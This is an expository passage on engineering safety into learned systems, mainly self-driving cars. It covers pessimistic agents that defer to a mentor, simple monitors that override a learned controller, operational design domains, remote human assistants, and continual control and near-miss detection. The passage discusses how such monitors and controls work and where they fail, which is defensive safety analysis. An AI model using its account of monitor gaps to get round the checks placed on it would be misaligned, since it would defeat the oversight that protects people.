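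Suppose three models have weights of 90, 8 and 2 per cent. A new shortcut is worth 10 points under the first two and −50 under the third, while the usual route is worth 8 under all of them. The shortcut is worth 8.8 points on average, so an agent that maximises the average takes it. A pessimistic agent with a level of 95 per cent also takes it, because the first two models total 98 per cent and it ignores the third. With a level of 99 per cent, it includes the third model and keeps to the usual route.

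Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, not cause an event of a kind that has never happened before. The designers do not have to name the event, which makes this one of the few results that deal directly with unknown unknowns. A very pessimistic agent would hardly explore, so it sometimes defers to a mentor. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and defers less and less.

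The proof requires that one of the agent's many models be true. An agent with so many models also needs far more computation than any real machine has, which is partly why Plaut and colleagues avoid this kind of inference. Many unprecedented events are good, but an agent this cautious would wait for its mentor to cause them first.

### A learned controller with a simple monitor

Engineers can use a less ambitious method now. Koopman and Wagner recommended pairing a complicated component, which may be learned, with a much simpler monitor that can override it. In a self-driving car, the learned component controls the driving, and the monitor checks only whether the car stays inside a safe envelope, a set of conditions that engineers derive by reasoning instead of from examples.

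For example, a car must always be able to stop before it reaches the nearest obstacle. If it travels at speed *v*, takes a time *ρ* to react and then slows down at a rate *a*, it covers *vρ* before it starts braking and *v*²/(2*a*) while braking. The monitor therefore intervenes if the free distance ahead falls below

*d* = *vρ* + *v*²/(2*a*).

At 20 metres a second (about 45 miles an hour), with half a second to react and braking at 7 metres per second squared, *d* is about 39 metres. The rule does not mention pedestrians, wheelchairs or bicycles. A distance sensor only has to detect that something solid is there, so the monitor can protect a person the learned component has failed to recognise.

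The envelope can also miss situations, because people write it and may not foresee them all. The value of 7 for *a* assumes a dry road. On ice, *a* may be about 1, and the stopping distance becomes 210 metres. If nobody thought of ice, the monitor will allow a speed at which the car can't stop in time. The formula also doesn't count flood water as an obstacle, so a monitor with only this rule would let a car drive into it. But the assumptions are visible in the formula, so a colleague from a colder country can question the value of *a*.

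False alarms are a problem here too. A monitor that brakes for steam or a drifting plastic bag annoys passengers and risks rear-end collisions, which creates pressure to weaken it, as with Uber's one-second delay.

### Restricting where the system operates

A developer can also keep the system away from conditions it was not trained for. An operational design domain might limit a self-driving truck to freeways, by day and in good weather. This removes many coverage gaps without the need to collect data on snow.

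The lorry then needs to detect when it leaves the domain. It can get its position from satellites, but it has to detect fog or rain with cameras and software that make mistakes, as the National Academies point out. To train such a detector, developers try to collect examples of every way to leave the domain, which again requires them to think of those ways. The weather can also change during a trip, so the lorry needs a safe way to finish or interrupt it.

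A restriction excludes only the hazards its designers anticipated. The National Academies describe public roads as an open world, where new kinds of vehicle and object will turn up even inside the permitted domain. For example, a car restricted to sunny freeways may still encounter a sofa on the road. A restriction works best where people control the surroundings, as in a warehouse, because they can keep new things out.

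### When stopping is dangerous

Most of these methods end in an instruction to stop, which is only sometimes safe. A car that stops on a level crossing or in a fast lane may cause the accident it was trying to avoid, and an aircraft can't stop at all. If *p* is the chance that carrying on will cause harm *H*, and stopping has an expected harm of *C*, the car should stop only if

*pH* > *C*.

Suppose *H* is 1,000 and the penalty for stopping on a quiet street is 1. The car should stop there if the chance of harm is above 0.1 per cent. If the penalty for stopping on a freeway is 100, the chance has to be above 10 per cent. In the example with a million inputs, 0.94 per cent of alarms were real. Assuming that every real alarm means harm if the car carries on, an alarm justifies stopping on the street but not on the freeway.

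In a new situation, a system can often do better than stopping or carrying on by reducing the possible harm while it gathers evidence. If a vehicle's cameras can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies suggest that the vehicle slow down and approach, since it may recognise the object from closer up. At night it can turn up its headlights. If the object is novel and looks capable of moving, the vehicle should give it plenty of room. These responses require an alarm early enough to leave time for them.

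### Remote assistants

Robotaxi companies rely on people for situations their software can't handle. Koopman considers this legitimate, and unavoidable for a long time for general use on public roads. He gives four conditions for doing it safely.

The car has to know when to ask for help, and it won't ask if it confidently misreads an unfamiliar scene. Koopman thinks this problem is far from solved, because learned systems tend to be overconfident in just the cases where they need help.

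The assistant also has to understand the situation, and a live picture may not show enough. Someone lying in the road may have tripped or been hit by the car, and a "road closed" sign may be a quarter of a mile behind the car. So the assistant may need to look at what happened before the request.

That may take tens of seconds, and the assistant needs enough control over the car to resolve the problem. Some companies may not allow assistants to move a vehicle remotely.

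Finally, assistants make mistakes, and the car usually can't detect them. If the car can't tell whether a light is red and asks an assistant, it can't check the answer. The assistant who misjudged a school bus in Austin made this kind of mistake. Koopman wants training, qualifications and monitoring to keep such errors rare.

Frequent false alarms make human mistakes more likely. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching cluttered pictures for a tool missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. In the million-input example, about one alarm in a hundred is real. A remote assistant's task differs from a laboratory search, but a person who has answered "carry on" a hundred times in a row may well give the same answer again without looking closely.

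Requests for help can also surge, as Waymo's did during a blackout. Koopman urges companies to plan for hurricanes and earthquakes before they have been through one. For instance, cars could be designed to park safely without help, which would at least keep them from blocking the streets while they wait.

### Safety as continual control and redesign

Each of these defences has gaps, and new situations keep arising. Dietterich therefore treats safety as a control problem that continues after the system is in use, an idea he takes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. A thermostat is a simple controller that keeps a room warm by reacting to disturbances such as an open window. In a safety-critical system, the controller consists mainly of people, including the operating company and its regulators. The disturbances include new situations, but also budget cuts and staff reductions, which gradually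 bring a system closer to being unsafe.

Dietterich proposes counting anomalies and near misses, because they can reveal a new kind of failure before anyone is hurt. Sensors can record some near misses directly, such as extreme braking or coming too close to another object, but others are easy to overlook. Suppose a car must stay at least two metres away from pedestrians, and one jumps out of its way just in time. The car's log records a distance of more than two metres. To recognise the near miss, the system has to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not jumped, which requires a causal model of the scene. Dietterich considers methods for detecting anomalies mature, but says that AI still needs methods for recognising near misses.

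The National Academies describe an outer loop for responding to new situations. When a new kind of vehicle appears on the roads, engineers collect examples of it, retrain the perception system, and change the planning software so that the car behaves properly around it. This makes the situation a known one, but only after somebody has met it. Koopman warns that the retraining may not work, and suspects that bad behaviour is especially hard to correct in systems that learn the whole task of driving from examples.

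Developers can start the loop before deployment by generating difficult cases. Dietterich describes AdvSim, a program that changes how other vehicles move in recorded traffic to cause the driving software as much trouble as possible. These changes increased collisions by 376 per cent. After retraining on these cases, the software still collided in 17.7 per cent of them, far more often than in normal traffic, because the program had picked the worst behaviour it could find. AdvSim can vary only what its designers allowed, in this case the paths of vehicles already in the recording.

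He also proposes a check for gaps between training examples. For two neighbouring examples *x*₁ and *x*₂, the developer looks for the point between them where the learned function *f* departs furthest from a straight line:

max over *α* of |*f*(*αx*₁ + (1 − *α*)*x*₂) − [*αf*(*x*₁) + (1 − *α*)*f*(*x*₂)]|, with *α* between 0 and 1.

A large value shows erratic behaviour, so the developer can collect an example there. This could help with Koopman's damp road, but not with his frozen one, which does not lie between any examples. The straight line is also an assumption. The first rain after a long dry spell lifts oil from the surface and can make a road more slippery than steady rain does, so the right speed for a damp road may not lie between the other two.

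Even a well-tested design can be fragile. Dietterich notes that engineers who optimise a system for cost and weight tend to design close to the limits set by known hazards, leaving little margin against others. He recommends keeping the simulations, data and hazard analyses ready so that engineers can resume the design process as soon as something unexpected appears. This costs money in years when nothing happens, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut the staff who would do the work.

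In the 2025 talk *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, Dietterich lists reasons why this approach is harder to apply to general-purpose AI. The range of possible harms is very wide, the technology changes often, and the organisations that would have to control it are poorly developed. Outside narrow applications, such systems also have no defined operational design domain. A company that uses a language model only to sort insurance claims can define one and watch for claims outside it, but the model's developer cannot, because customers keep finding new uses for the model.
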